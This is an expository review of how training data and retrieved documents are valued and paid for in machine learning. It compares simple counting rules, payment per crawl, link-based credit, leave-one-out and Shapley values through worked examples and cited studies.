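# Valuing training data and retrieved documents in machine learning: simple rules compared with Shapley values

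## What it means to value a training source or a retrieved document

Data valuation assigns a number to each piece of data that a machine-learning system uses, based on how much that piece contributes to the system's performance. A piece can be as small as one patient's medical record or as large as a newspaper's archive. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) lists the usual reasons for doing this: deciding what data to acquire, finding poor or redundant data, and paying the people who supplied the data.

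Payment is the most contested of these. Search engines now often answer a question outright, and fewer readers visit the pages the answer draws on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate that, as of September 2025, click-through rates to ordinary search results were 62% lower when Google showed an AI-written overview. Some publishers have sued and others have signed licences. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points out that licences work for a few large publishers but not for the many small ones, because negotiating with each costs too much. Paying small sources at scale therefore requires a rule that sets each source's payment. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of any group effort. The alternatives include much simpler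 rules, such as paying by the word.

### Training data and retrieved documents

A model can learn from a source during training or read it when it answers, and the two cases need different tests.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) set up the problem of valuing training data in a form that later work has largely kept. Their setup has three parts: a fixed set of training data, a learning algorithm that turns data into a model, and a score for the model's performance. In their example, 1,000 patients each provide a medical history and a record of whether they had heart disease, and the problem is how to compensate each patient. The algorithm trains a small neural network on these records, and the score is the network's accuracy on a separate set of patients. Measuring the effect of one patient's record requires training another network without it and comparing the two. Every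 subset of the data to be tested therefore requires its own training run, with the algorithm and its settings unchanged so that only the data varies.

Measuring a record's value by retraining is inconvenient for a small network and prohibitive for a large language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) also describes a conceptual problem. Training involves chance, for instance in which examples the algorithm processes together, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Retraining therefore measures what a record contributes to the learning algorithm on average. An owner who wants a share of the income from the particular model a company sells needs a slightly different measure, which is the record's contribution to that model.

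The other case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a collection for documents relevant to a user's query, typically scoring each document separately. A language model then receives the query and the top few documents, and writes its answer from those documents. This keeps answers closer to current material and makes the model less likely to make things up. AI search engines such as Perplexity often work this way.

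Valuing retrieved documents doesn't require retraining the model. Testing a subset of the documents means giving the model only that subset and having it write the answer again. The grade for the new answer can come from user ratings, the time users spend reading, or a model judge, which is a language model instructed to score the answer's quality. In the most direct version that Patel and colleagues describe, each subset's score is this grade minus the grade the model earns with no documents.

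That subtraction matters because a model may already know the answer, and the documents would otherwise get credit for it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* by asking about invented events. Without documents, their four models answered between 2% and 4% of the questions correctly. The researchers mention an earlier test on real-world facts in which the model answered roughly 20% correctly with no evidence.

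Regenerating an answer takes far less compute than training a large model, but it has to be repeated for every query. Ye and Yoganarasimhan retrieved eight product reviews per query. Eight documents have 255 non-empty subsets, so an exact calculation requires 255 summaries and 255 grades for one question. Each value also applies only to its query. A document that is essential for a rare question can be worth less overall than one that helps a little with many common questions.

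### Source, coalition and value function

Both cases have the same mathematical form, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups create and divide a joint gain.

A *source* is the unit that receives a value: a data point, a dataset, a document, or all the works of one owner. The choice of unit is open. Ghorbani and Zou value individual patients in one experiment and 22 British health centres in another. A *coalition* is any subset of the sources, including the empty set and the full set. The *value function*, v(S), is the score that the system reaches when it uses only the sources in the coalition S. For the two settings it looks like this:

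```
training:   v(S) = score of the model trained on S
retrieval:  v(S) = grade of the answer written from S
                   − grade of the answer written from no documents
```

The empty coalition usually scores zero by convention. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) includes this in its definition of a game, and the subtraction in the retrieval formula guarantees it.

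The *marginal contribution* of a source i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With n sources, each source has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others. Rules that test what a source adds differ mainly in which of these contributions they use and how they weight them.

The numbers vary because sources interact. *Redundancy* means that two or more sources supply the same thing, so each adds little once another is present. *Complementarity* means that sources are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. For a pair, one subtraction tells them apart:

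```
v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j})
```

A negative result means the pair is redundant, a positive one means it is complementary, and zero means the two values add up. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) draws the same distinction between retrievers with a measure from information theory, but with the signs reversed. Some authors use "complementary" more loosely, for sources that each bring different information. That alone does not meet the stricter definition used here, which requires the pair to be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

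Redundancy is probably normal in retrieval. A retriever looks for documents that match one query, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents gathered this way tend to overlap.

### Two small examples

Suppose a user asks why a bridge closed and when it will reopen. A complete answer includes the cause (fact X), which adds 6 points to the score, and the reopening date (fact Y), which adds 4. The retriever returns four documents.

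| Document | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 words | fact X |
| B | 300 words | fact X |
| C | 100 words | fact Y, which no other document has |
| D | 700 words | on topic, but neither fact |

The value function v(S) is 6 if S contains A or B (or both), plus 4 if S contains C. The four documents form sixteen coalitions, which have only four different scores.

| Score v(S) | Coalitions |
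|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set; D |
| 4 | C; CD |
| 6 | A; B; AB; AD; BD; ABD |
| 10 | AC; BC; ABC; ACD; BCD; ABCD |

Document A's marginal contribution is 6 to any coalition without B and 0 to any coalition with B, and the same holds for B with respect to A. C always contributes 4 and D always contributes 0. A and B are redundant because together they are worth 6, the same as either alone (6 − 6 − 6 = −6). A and C together are worth 10, the sum of their separate values (10 − 6 − 4 = 0). Only A and B are hard to value, because fact X earns 6 points and it is not obvious how much of that belongs to each document.

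The example simplifies by treating A and B as perfect substitutes, so that the second adds nothing to the first. Ross and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models between one and five documents that all supported the same answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies of it, and 71.6% with five machine-made paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly. The gain remained when the researchers kept only questions whose documents never explicitly stated the answer.

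Perfect redundancy thus models copies and rewordings well, but separately written articles only roughly. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had already found the answer in each document alone, so the extra documents probably helped partly by giving a weaker model more chances to catch the fact. For the bridge example, it is simplest to imagine B as a shortened rewrite of A.

Complementarity needs its own example, because no pair among the four documents has it. Take a question that requires two steps: in which town was the architect of a certain library born? Document E names the architect without saying where the architect was born. Document F is a biography that gives the birthplace and never mentions the library. Together they answer the question and score 10. Apart they are useless:

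```
v({E}) = 0     v({F}) = 0     v({E, F}) = 10
```

E contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 10 to a coalition that contains F, so the order in which the two are added determines which one gets all the credit. Researchers call questions of this kind multi-hop, and Patel and colleagues tested their method on two standard collections of them, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Real cases are seldom this simple, since a model may be able to name the library's designer without E, in which case F alone would be enough.

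### What a value is relative to

Each of these values depends on the model, the score and the other sources present. Unlike a document's length, its value can therefore change while the document stays the same.

The bridge example shows all three kinds of dependence. If the language model had learned the reopening date in training, it would earn 4 points with no documents, and C would add nothing. If the user cared mainly about the date and the score gave 9 points to Y and 1 to X, C would be worth far more than A and B together. And if B were removed from the collection, A would become the only source of X. Sim, Xu and Low (2022), in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, treat this last kind of dependence as desirable in a valuation. When one owner's dataset comes to include a copy of a second owner's data, they argue, a third owner's data should gain value relative to the second's.

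Dependence on the score is more troublesome, because several scores are often equally defensible. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) ranks the training points of eight public datasets by Shapley value, once with accuracy as the score and once with F1, a standard alternative that balances missed cases against false alarms. It compares the two rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order). The correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where points that ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other. These figures barely changed over five repetitions, so estimation error is an unlikely explanation. The valuation rule also matters. The correlation on the credit dataset was 0.87 with the Banzhaf value, which averages a source's marginal contributions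 with equal weight on every coalition of the others.

When valuing training data, the value function has to score every coalition, including ones too small for anyone to train a model on. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, take a regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, so the analyst could switch to a method that copes with little data or treat such coalitions as worthless. Both choices are reasonable and leave the model trained on the full data unchanged, but they can assign noticeably different values to the same records. A source's stated value is therefore incomplete without the value function used to calculate it.

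### Loss, shares and selection

Even after the value function is chosen, "what is this source worth?" can be at least three different questions, and much confusion in the field comes from answering one when someone has asked another.

The value of a source can mean how much performance would be lost without it. If a publisher threatens to withdraw an archive, both the publisher and the company using the archive want to know this. The loss is the system's score with the source minus its score without it. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls retraining without a record the "most direct and conceptually faithful approach to data valuation", which is right if the aim is to measure this loss. But the losses for individual sources need not add up to the total value of all the sources, and someone dividing a fixed sum of money among them needs values that do.

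That person is asking how to share a total. In the bridge example, the task is to divide 10 points among four documents in a way the owners could accept as fair. The value function alone does not determine the shares, so we also need conditions for fairness, such as equal pay for sources that contribute equally. Sim and colleagues note that the size of the numbers matters for dividing revenue, whereas explaining a model's behaviour often requires only the ranking.

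Or the question may be which data to keep or buy. This is a choice between sets, and it can be stated without valuing any individual source. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as finding the subset of a given size with the highest v or, for a buyer who already holds some data, as comparing v after adding each candidate. The best two of the four bridge documents are C and either A or B. A buyer who already has A should buy C, which raises the score from 6 to 10, and should pay nothing for B, though B is worth 6 to a buyer who has only C.

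Keeping the sources with the largest shares can fail to give the best selection, as a small example from the same paper shows. Three clients supply training data, and the test covers three kinds of cases equally. In the first scenario, each client holds data on a different kind. In the second, clients 1 and 2 hold identical data covering two of the kinds, and client 3 holds data on the remaining kind. The Shapley value gives every client one third in both scenarios. Yet clients 1 and 3 together score 2/3 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, while clients 1 and 2 score 2/3 in both. The three equal shares alone therefore don't show whether the choice of pair matters. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, note that duplicates can all have similarly high values, so a buyer who picks the highest-valued sources may end up with several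 copies of the same data.

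## Counting rules: length, presence, equal shares, relevance and links

The simplest way to divide money among sources is to count something about each one and pay in proportion. If cᵢ is the count for source i and N is the full set of sources, the formula is

```
payment to i = v(N) × cᵢ ÷ (sum of the counts for all sources)
```

Counting rules value a source by its word count, presence in a dataset, relevance score, crawler visits or links. They take little compute because none of them requires running the model without a source to see what changes. For the same reason, they don't separate useful sources from useless ones unless the count happens to correlate with usefulness.

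The bridge example divides 10 points among A, B, C and D. A and B both give the cause of the closure, C gives the reopening date, and D gives neither. The sections below explain the assumptions behind each row.

| What the rule counts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the document | 4.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Presence among the retrieved documents | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
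| Relevance score | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Crawls in a month | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Links in the answer | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Words in the answer, credited by link | 7.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |

No row of the table divides all 10 points by contribution. Doing so would give D nothing and C 4, and leave 6 for A and B to share in some proportion.

### Length

The length rule gives each document points in proportion to its share of the total words, or of the tokens, which are the word fragments that language models process. It requires only the files and very little computation. A has 900 of the 2,000 words, so it gets 4.5 points. D gets 3.5 points for 700 words that don't help, while C gets 0.5, although it is the only source of the reopening date.

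This gives owners a reason to pad their pages. If D's owner doubled the page to 1,400 words with similar filler, D's payment would rise to 5.19 and C's would fall to 0.37, even though the answer would stay the same. Owners also earn less for writing concisely. B covers the cause in a third of A's space and earns a third as much.

Paying by length is easier to defend for large training datasets, because one owner's archive may be a thousand times the size of another's. But a million words of legal boilerplate would still earn as much as a million words of reporting.

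### Presence and equal shares

Presence is a count that can only be 1 or 0. Paying out a fixed sum by presence means splitting it equally among the sources that are present. The split depends on where the payer looks, because a source can be present in the training set, among the retrieved documents, or in the finished answer.

Each place requires a different record. For training data, somebody has to keep a list of what went in and let the owners see it. This often doesn't happen. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports a House of Lords committee's finding that limited disclosure makes it hard for rights holders to know whether companies have used their works. For retrieved documents, the search system's log is enough. For the answer, the payer has to connect particular text to particular sources, usually by relying on links.

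In the bridge example, counting presence in the retrieved set gives every document 2.5 points, including D. Real retrieval also returns documents like D. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan asked about the quality of a wireless controller, one of the eight retrieved reviews was titled "Quality" but praised the fast shipping and said that a grandson had loved the gift. An equal split would give its author the same share as the reviewer who wrote that these controllers last much longer than off-brand ones.

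Equal shares also depend on choices unrelated to content. If the search system returned four useless documents in addition to the original four, C's payment would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. If A's owner published the article as two pages and the system returned both, that owner would collect 4 points instead of 2.5. The rule therefore rewards owners for splitting their content into as many retrievable pieces as possible.

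A flat payment per work is the equivalent for training data. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The claims in the settlement concerned the company's downloading of pirated copies. A uniform amount makes more sense as a remedy for copying than as a measure of what each book contributed to the model, since it gives a popular textbook and a forgotten novel the same value.

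Equal shares can also affect who stays in the market. The stock photography company Shutterstock has a Contributor Fund for people whose work trains its AI. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, analyse a simplified scheme inspired by it. In their model, a platform sells the work of two creators of different quality alongside content from an AI trained on both creators' work. The platform divides a fixed fraction of the AI revenue equally between the creators who contribute training data. The lower-quality creator stays on as a data supplier even after the AI has taken all of that creator's sales, and even when the creator's data improve the AI only slightly. If the platform instead weights payments by contribution to AI quality, such a creator may earn too little to stay.

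Whether that counts against equal shares depends on what the payments are for. A platform that wants a broad supply of new work may be willing to overpay small contributors. The model also leaves out redundancy, because in it each creator's data add a fixed amount to AI quality whatever the other creator supplies. So it can't show what happens when equal shares pay for many versions of the same thing.

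### Relevance scores

A retriever already scores documents to choose among them, so dividing credit by relevance requires only saving those scores. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's system, for instance, software turns the query and each review into a list of numbers and measures how similar each review's list is to the query's. The bridge example assumes scores of 0.8 each for A and B and 0.6 each for C and D. The scores total 2.8, so A and B each get 10 × 0.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 2.86 points, and C and D each get about 2.14.

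This is close to an equal split and has two of the same problems. D gets as large a share as C because it is on the same topic, though it answers neither part of the question. B gets its full share despite repeating A, because the retriever scores each document against the query independently of the others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also object that relevance weighting credits redundant copies again.

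Only the order of the scores matters for retrieval, but payments also depend on their ratios. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave the order unchanged, so the system would retrieve the same documents. But the scores would now be 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the payments would be 3.75, 3.75, 1.25 and 1.25. Retrieval gives no basis for deciding which set of payments is right. A company that switched to a retriever with a different scale could change everyone's income even if the system's answers stayed the same.

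Owners would also have a reason to tailor their documents to the retriever, for example by repeating the words that users are likely to type. Website owners already do this for search engines, because a higher ranking brings more visitors.

### Payment per crawl

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. More than 20% of the web uses its network, so it can intercept the crawlers that fetch pages for AI companies. It opened a private beta of its pay-per-crawl system in July 2025.

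Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, a site owner chooses whether to allow, block or charge each crawler, and sets one price for all the crawlers it charges. If a crawler's request includes an offer to pay, the crawler receives the page. Otherwise, Cloudflare says, the site returns a "payment required" message with the price. According to the *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, a crawler pays again each time it fetches the same page but pays nothing for a failed request. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) added an option to make chosen pages free, such as a homepage. The documentation's example price is one US cent per request, and Cloudflare pays publishers monthly.

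This scheme sets a price rather than dividing a fixed total, so the row in the table shows only proportions. The proportions are for a hypothetical month in which all four sites charged the same price and the crawler fetched A and B once each, C twice and D six times, perhaps because D's page displays a new date every day. D would then earn more than the other three documents combined.

Cloudflare itself calls crawling "a crude measure of value". In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post on the company's blog, Conroy points out that a page crawled once may appear in thousands of answers, while other pages are crawled constantly and never used. The company estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Charging for repeat visits at least gives AI companies a reason to make fewer of them.

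The company has therefore begun moving to what it calls Pay Per Use. One early partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it. The trade outlet PPC Land noted in July 2026 that neither arrangement came with published prices.

Cloudflare's Pay Per Use entered beta on September 30, 2026. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). Charging by request continues in another form, through a gateway for AI agents that Cloudflare is also testing (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026).

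Counting uses reflects value better than counting crawls, but it still doesn't measure how much a document contributed. Ceramic's rule pays for each document in the retrieved set, so it would pay for D whenever D appeared in the results. Paying per use also changes who does the counting. Cloudflare can see crawls on its own network, but uses happen inside the AI company's system, so the publisher has to rely on that company's report.

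### Links and the words attached to them

AI search engines usually link the sentences in their answers to sources, and these links are a convenient record of which sources matter. The simplest rule divides the money equally among the linked documents. If the answer has a 30-word sentence about the cause, linked to A, and a 10-word sentence about the date, linked to C, then A and C earn 5 points each.

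This rule improves on the earlier ones because D earns nothing. But B also earns nothing, though it contains the same fact as A. If the model had linked the first sentence to B, the 5 points would have gone to B's owner. When documents are duplicates, the model's choice of link decides who gets the money. Across many queries, a slight tendency to link to longer pages or better-known sites could create a large difference in income.

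Linking to both documents still gives the wrong total. If the first sentence linked to A and B and the second to C, each document would get 3.33 points, and fact X would account for 6.67 points instead of 5 only because two pages state it.

Variation between runs might even out some of this. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that research on citation accuracy had not examined whether repeated runs of the same query cite the same sources. If the model linked to A in half of the runs and to B in the other half, their owners would each earn 2.5 points on average, which is reasonable for identical documents. If the model always linked to A, it would be more consistent, but B's owner would earn less.

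Perplexity announced a subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025. Publishers' revenue from it depends partly on how often Perplexity's answers cite them and partly on visits and on actions by AI agents.

A finer version of the rule counts the words attached to each link. Its formula comes from research on *generative engine optimization*, which is the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI answers feature them more prominently. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, proposed two measures of how visible a source is in an answer:

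```
word count:         words in sentences that cite i
                    ÷ words in all sentences

position-adjusted:  the same, but with each sentence's words
                    multiplied by e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)
```

When a sentence cites several sources, each source gets an equal share of the sentence's words. The position adjustment gives more weight to early sentences, which users are more likely to read.

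In the bridge example, the word-count measure gives A three quarters of the answer's 40 words, or 7.5 points, and C 2.5. Adjusting for position and rescaling to a total of 10 gives A about 8.3 and C about 1.7. C contributes 4 points of value in either case, but it receives less because a date takes fewer words to state than a cause. The position adjustment lowers C's share further because the model put the date second, so C would receive more for the same fact if the answer began with the reopening date.

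Aggarwal and colleagues meant these measures to help website owners track their visibility, and did not propose them as a payment rule. Their experiments are still a useful preview of what owners would do if they were paid according to these measures. They collected 10,000 queries, each with the text of the top five Google results, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers with citations. For each query, they picked one source at random, had a language model rewrite it in a particular way, and compared its visibility before and after.

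Rewriting a page raised its visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% in a test on Perplexity. Adding quotations, statistics and citations worked particularly well. Some of these changes may make a page more informative, while others that were tested, such as a more authoritative tone, mainly alter its presentation. The visibility measures can't distinguish between the two because they track how much of the answer cites the page, not whether the answer improved.

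Later work has kept the same measures. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures visibility by word count, position and a combination of the two, but scores the usefulness of the answers separately. A payment rule based on visibility alone would leave out usefulness. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most of these experiments also keep the set of retrieved documents fixed, so much of what one source gains in its share of the answer must come from the other retrieved documents.

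### How well links match the sources a model used

The discussion of links so far assumes that a link identifies a source the model used. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), following earlier work by Wallat and colleagues, sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The document must be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have influenced it. The third condition excludes cases where the model writes from memory and adds a plausible link afterwards.

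Support is the easier condition to check, since a person or another model can compare the sentence with the linked page. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* reports that earlier research by Liu and colleagues found that AI search systems frequently cite sources that don't support the claims beside them. Many failures are partial. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores each citing sentence on five levels because a yes-or-no judgment misses common distortions, such as dropping an important qualifier or reversing the direction of a finding. Anyone designing a payment rule would have to decide whether to pay the source in such cases. Arguably they should, since the model did use the page.

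When several AI agents work together, a false claim can gain links to sources as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces one case in which a search tool invented a claim, other agents passed it on, and the reader received it with citations to real articles that didn't contain it. Payment by link would have rewarded those articles' publishers for something they hadn't written.

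Influence is harder to check, because it requires removing a document and generating the answer again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) did both kinds of check on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA. A small language model received ten passages for each question and could cite two. Across 7,405 questions, its citations scored an average of 71.6% for agreement with the documents HotpotQA marks as evidence. Only 53.5% of its answers were correct, so good citations often accompanied a wrong answer.

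The researchers then examined influence in individual examples. In one, they asked the model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly, and its citations passed the check. But when the researchers removed the passages one at a time, removing one of the cited passages changed the output only slightly, while removing any of seven uncited passages changed it noticeably.

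That mismatch is striking, but it is weak evidence about links in general. The researchers did not run the removal test on the full set of questions because it would have required about eleven model runs per question, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are. Their threshold also adjusts to each question so that roughly half of the passages count as influential. Since the model can cite only two of the ten passages, some uncited influence is almost inevitable. Finally, the test mostly measures changes in wording, so a passage can count as influential even if the answer remains correct without it.

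Redundancy also makes the effect of removing a document harder to interpret. If the bridge answer links to A and a researcher removes A, the model can take the same fact from B and write nearly the same sentence, so A would appear to have little influence even though the model had used it. A weak effect on removal doesn't prove that a link is wrong, and it would be a mistake to cut A's payment on that basis alone.

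### The case for counting

The main argument for these rules is that counting words or reading a log takes almost no computing power, while testing every subset of the retrieved documents can require generating hundreds of extra answers to a single question. If a query earns a fraction of a cent, calculating precise shares could easily cost more than the query earns.

Counts are also easier to audit. Two parties who disagree about a document's length can both count the words, but a dispute about how much it improved an answer involves the choice of model, the scoring method and random variation between runs. In pay-per-crawl, the response to each successful request includes the charge, and Cloudflare advises crawler operators to save these figures. Sellers have a weaker audit trail than buyers because publishers can't currently see the balance they have accrued. Relevance scores and reports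 of use are even harder for outsiders to verify because the AI company produces them.

A flat price also makes an owner's income easier to predict. An owner who charges one cent per crawl knows that a thousand crawls will bring in ten dollars, whoever else publishes on the same subject. If payments followed contributions instead, A's owner could suddenly lose income because someone else had posted a rewrite. That may be fair in the sense that the buyer no longer needs A as much, but a newsroom is hard to fund with such unpredictable income.

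Counting rules give up some accuracy for these advantages, and the amount depends on the sources. If ten contributors supply similar amounts of equally useful and mostly different material, an equal split will be close to any sensible measure of contribution. The errors grow when some sources are useless or repeat one another, as in the bridge example.

Researchers have tested these counting rules less than their confident tone suggests. In a June 2025 version of their paper, Ye and Yoganarasimhan dismissed word count, presence and links in a footnote, arguing against them without measuring how they performed. Their experiments compared only different ways of approximating the Shapley value. In the July 2026 version, they measure equal and relevance-weighted shares and find that both differ substantially from Shapley values, but they still leave word counts and links out of the comparison.

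## Leave-one-out: deleting a source and measuring the loss

The most direct way to test what a source contributes is to delete it and see how much worse the system does. The loss is the source's *leave-one-out value*:

```
leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)
```

This is the source's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. Its marginal contributions to smaller coalitions play no part.

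Valuing n sources takes n + 1 scores, one for the full set and one for each set with one source missing. With training data, that means training and testing n + 1 models, so Ghorbani and Zou's example of 1,000 patients would require 1,001 networks. With retrieved documents, the language model writes n + 1 answers and a judge grades each one. The grade for an answer without documents isn't needed because it cancels out in the subtraction. The eight product reviews in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's study would take nine summaries per query instead of 255.

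### Redundant and complementary sources

The four bridge documents together score 10. Removing each one in turn gives these values:

| Document removed | Score without it | Leave-one-out value | Rescaled to total 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |

C and D get what they should, but the values total only 4, so no source gets the 6 points for fact X. A and B each get zero because when one is deleted, the other still supplies the cause of the closure.

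A and B have the same value as D, zero, which is dangerous for anyone using these values to clean up a dataset. An engineer who deleted every document with a value of zero would lose both A and B, and the score would fall from 10 to 4. Recalculating after each deletion is safer, because B's value rises to 6 once A is gone, but it takes a new round of runs each time. It also doesn't help with payment, because A and B are equally useful and the order of deletion would decide which owner was paid.

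Complementary sources cause the opposite error. In the library example, removing either E or F takes the score from 10 to 0, so each gets 10. Paying both sources these values would cost 20 for an answer worth 10.

Rescaling the values to the right total doesn't fix this. In the bridge example, C would get all 10 points, 6 of them for a fact it doesn't contain. If C weren't there, every value would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. Rescaling does give E and F a reasonable 5 each when they are the only documents. But suppose document G answers a separate part of the question and is worth 10 by itself. The total is now 20, and all three documents have a leave-one-out value of 10, so each gets 6.67 after rescaling. E and F together get 13.33 for a joint contribution of 10, and G gets 3.33 less than it contributes.

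Ghorbani and Zou reject leave-one-out, arguing that it fails their conditions for equitable valuation. The first version of their paper lists three conditions: a source that never changes the score gets zero, two interchangeable sources get equal values, and values add up in the same way as scores when the score is a sum of separate scores. Leave-one-out meets all three (A and B, for instance, are interchangeable and get the same value). It does fail the requirement that the values add up to v(N), but that condition is not on the list.

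### Evidence on redundancy

Copies are a well-known problem for leave-one-out on training data. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends on a few key data points. If one of those points has an exact copy in the dataset, removing it changes nothing, so its leave-one-out value is zero or close to zero, however important the point is.

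*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares leave-one-out with the Shapley value, which averages a source's marginal contributions over every order in which the sources could be added. The sources were three AI agents that answered medical questions together. A model judge scored the answers from every non-empty subset of the agents against a weighted checklist, so the Shapley values are exact. In one case the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, while the leave-one-out values were 0, 8 and 0.

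The scores indicate redundancy between the agents, although the paper presents this case as one without redundancy and attributes the difference to cooperation. Shapley values add up to the full score, so the three agents together scored 14. If adding an agent never lowers the score, only one set of coalition scores fits both the Shapley and the leave-one-out values: agent A scores 6 alone, agent B scores 14 alone, and the two together score 14. B therefore covers everything that A does, and the missing 6 points are the ones that both agents supply, as in the bridge example. If the agents had complemented each other, the leave-one-out values would have been too high.

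The researchers also gave every agent an identical clone. The leave-one-out values then had a rank correlation of 0 with the Shapley values. The set-up guarantees this result, because a clone can always replace the missing agent. A more informative version used four agents and no clones. The rank correlation was 0.443, so leave-one-out often ranked agents differently from the Shapley values even when the agents were distinct.

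*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, using a system that decides which sentences to keep before a language model reads a long text. A small neural network estimates the value of any set of sentences, and a valuation rule turns those estimates into a score for each sentence. The researchers kept the network fixed and changed only the rule, so any difference in results comes from the rule. In one example, the question is what the current standard dose of a painkiller is and who issued it.

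| Content of the sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| The old manual says 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| The dose is now 8 mg (two sentences) | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the change (two sentences) | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Irrelevant notices (four sentences) | between −0.1 and 0 | between −0.1 and 0 |

Under leave-one-out, both facts that answer the question score about the same as a notice about hallway lights. The ten leave-one-out values assign a total credit of 0.1, compared with 2.9 for the Shapley values.

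Chen and colleagues built this example to expose the weakness, but on ordinary benchmarks they found almost no difference between leave-one-out and Shapley values. On HotpotQA, a useful sentence outranked a useless one in 78.4% of pairs with Shapley values and 77.9% with leave-one-out, which took less than half the time. In another test, the system had to retain five facts that were hidden in a long text. Leave-one-out did better than Shapley estimates based on 50 or 200 random orders, and the Shapley estimates matched it only at 500. Leave-one-out did this well even though the researchers had trained the network specifically to give useful sentences higher Shapley values. But these benchmarks test only which sentences to keep, and a rule that ranks sentences well can still divide money badly.

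This matters more in practice when sources often repeat each other. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines long documents such as company reports, where a number from a chart often reappears in the text. In one retrieval benchmark, 52% of questions involved a fact stated in at least two of the retrieved passages or images. In another benchmark, about a fifth of questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the passages listed as evidence, including 14 of the 26 questions on financial reports. Human review suggested that the true rates are somewhat higher.

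The researchers then took questions with such copies and hid parts of the documents from four models. When they hid only the listed evidence, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every known copy, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the correct answers, hiding the listed evidence made no difference even though the answer depended on the fact in it. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all four. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deleting one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, while deleting every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact, though neither test shows which copy the model read.

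### Deleting groups of similar sources

The obvious remedy is to delete similar sources together. Removing A and B as a group lowers the score from 10 to 4, so the group is worth 6. With C worth 4 and D worth 0, the values add up to 10. Someone still has to divide the 6 points between A and B, but an equal split is easy to defend when two documents contain the same information.

The result depends on how the sources are grouped. If the groups were A with C and B with D, they would be worth 4 and 0, and 6 points would again be missing. If all three useful documents formed one group because they concern the same bridge, the group would be worth 10, and an equal split would give C 3.33 instead of 4. Trying every grouping is impractical, because a dataset of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs alone, and some redundancy shows up only when three or more copies are deleted together. Some sources also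 don't fit into one group, such as an article that shares one fact with a second article and another fact with a third.

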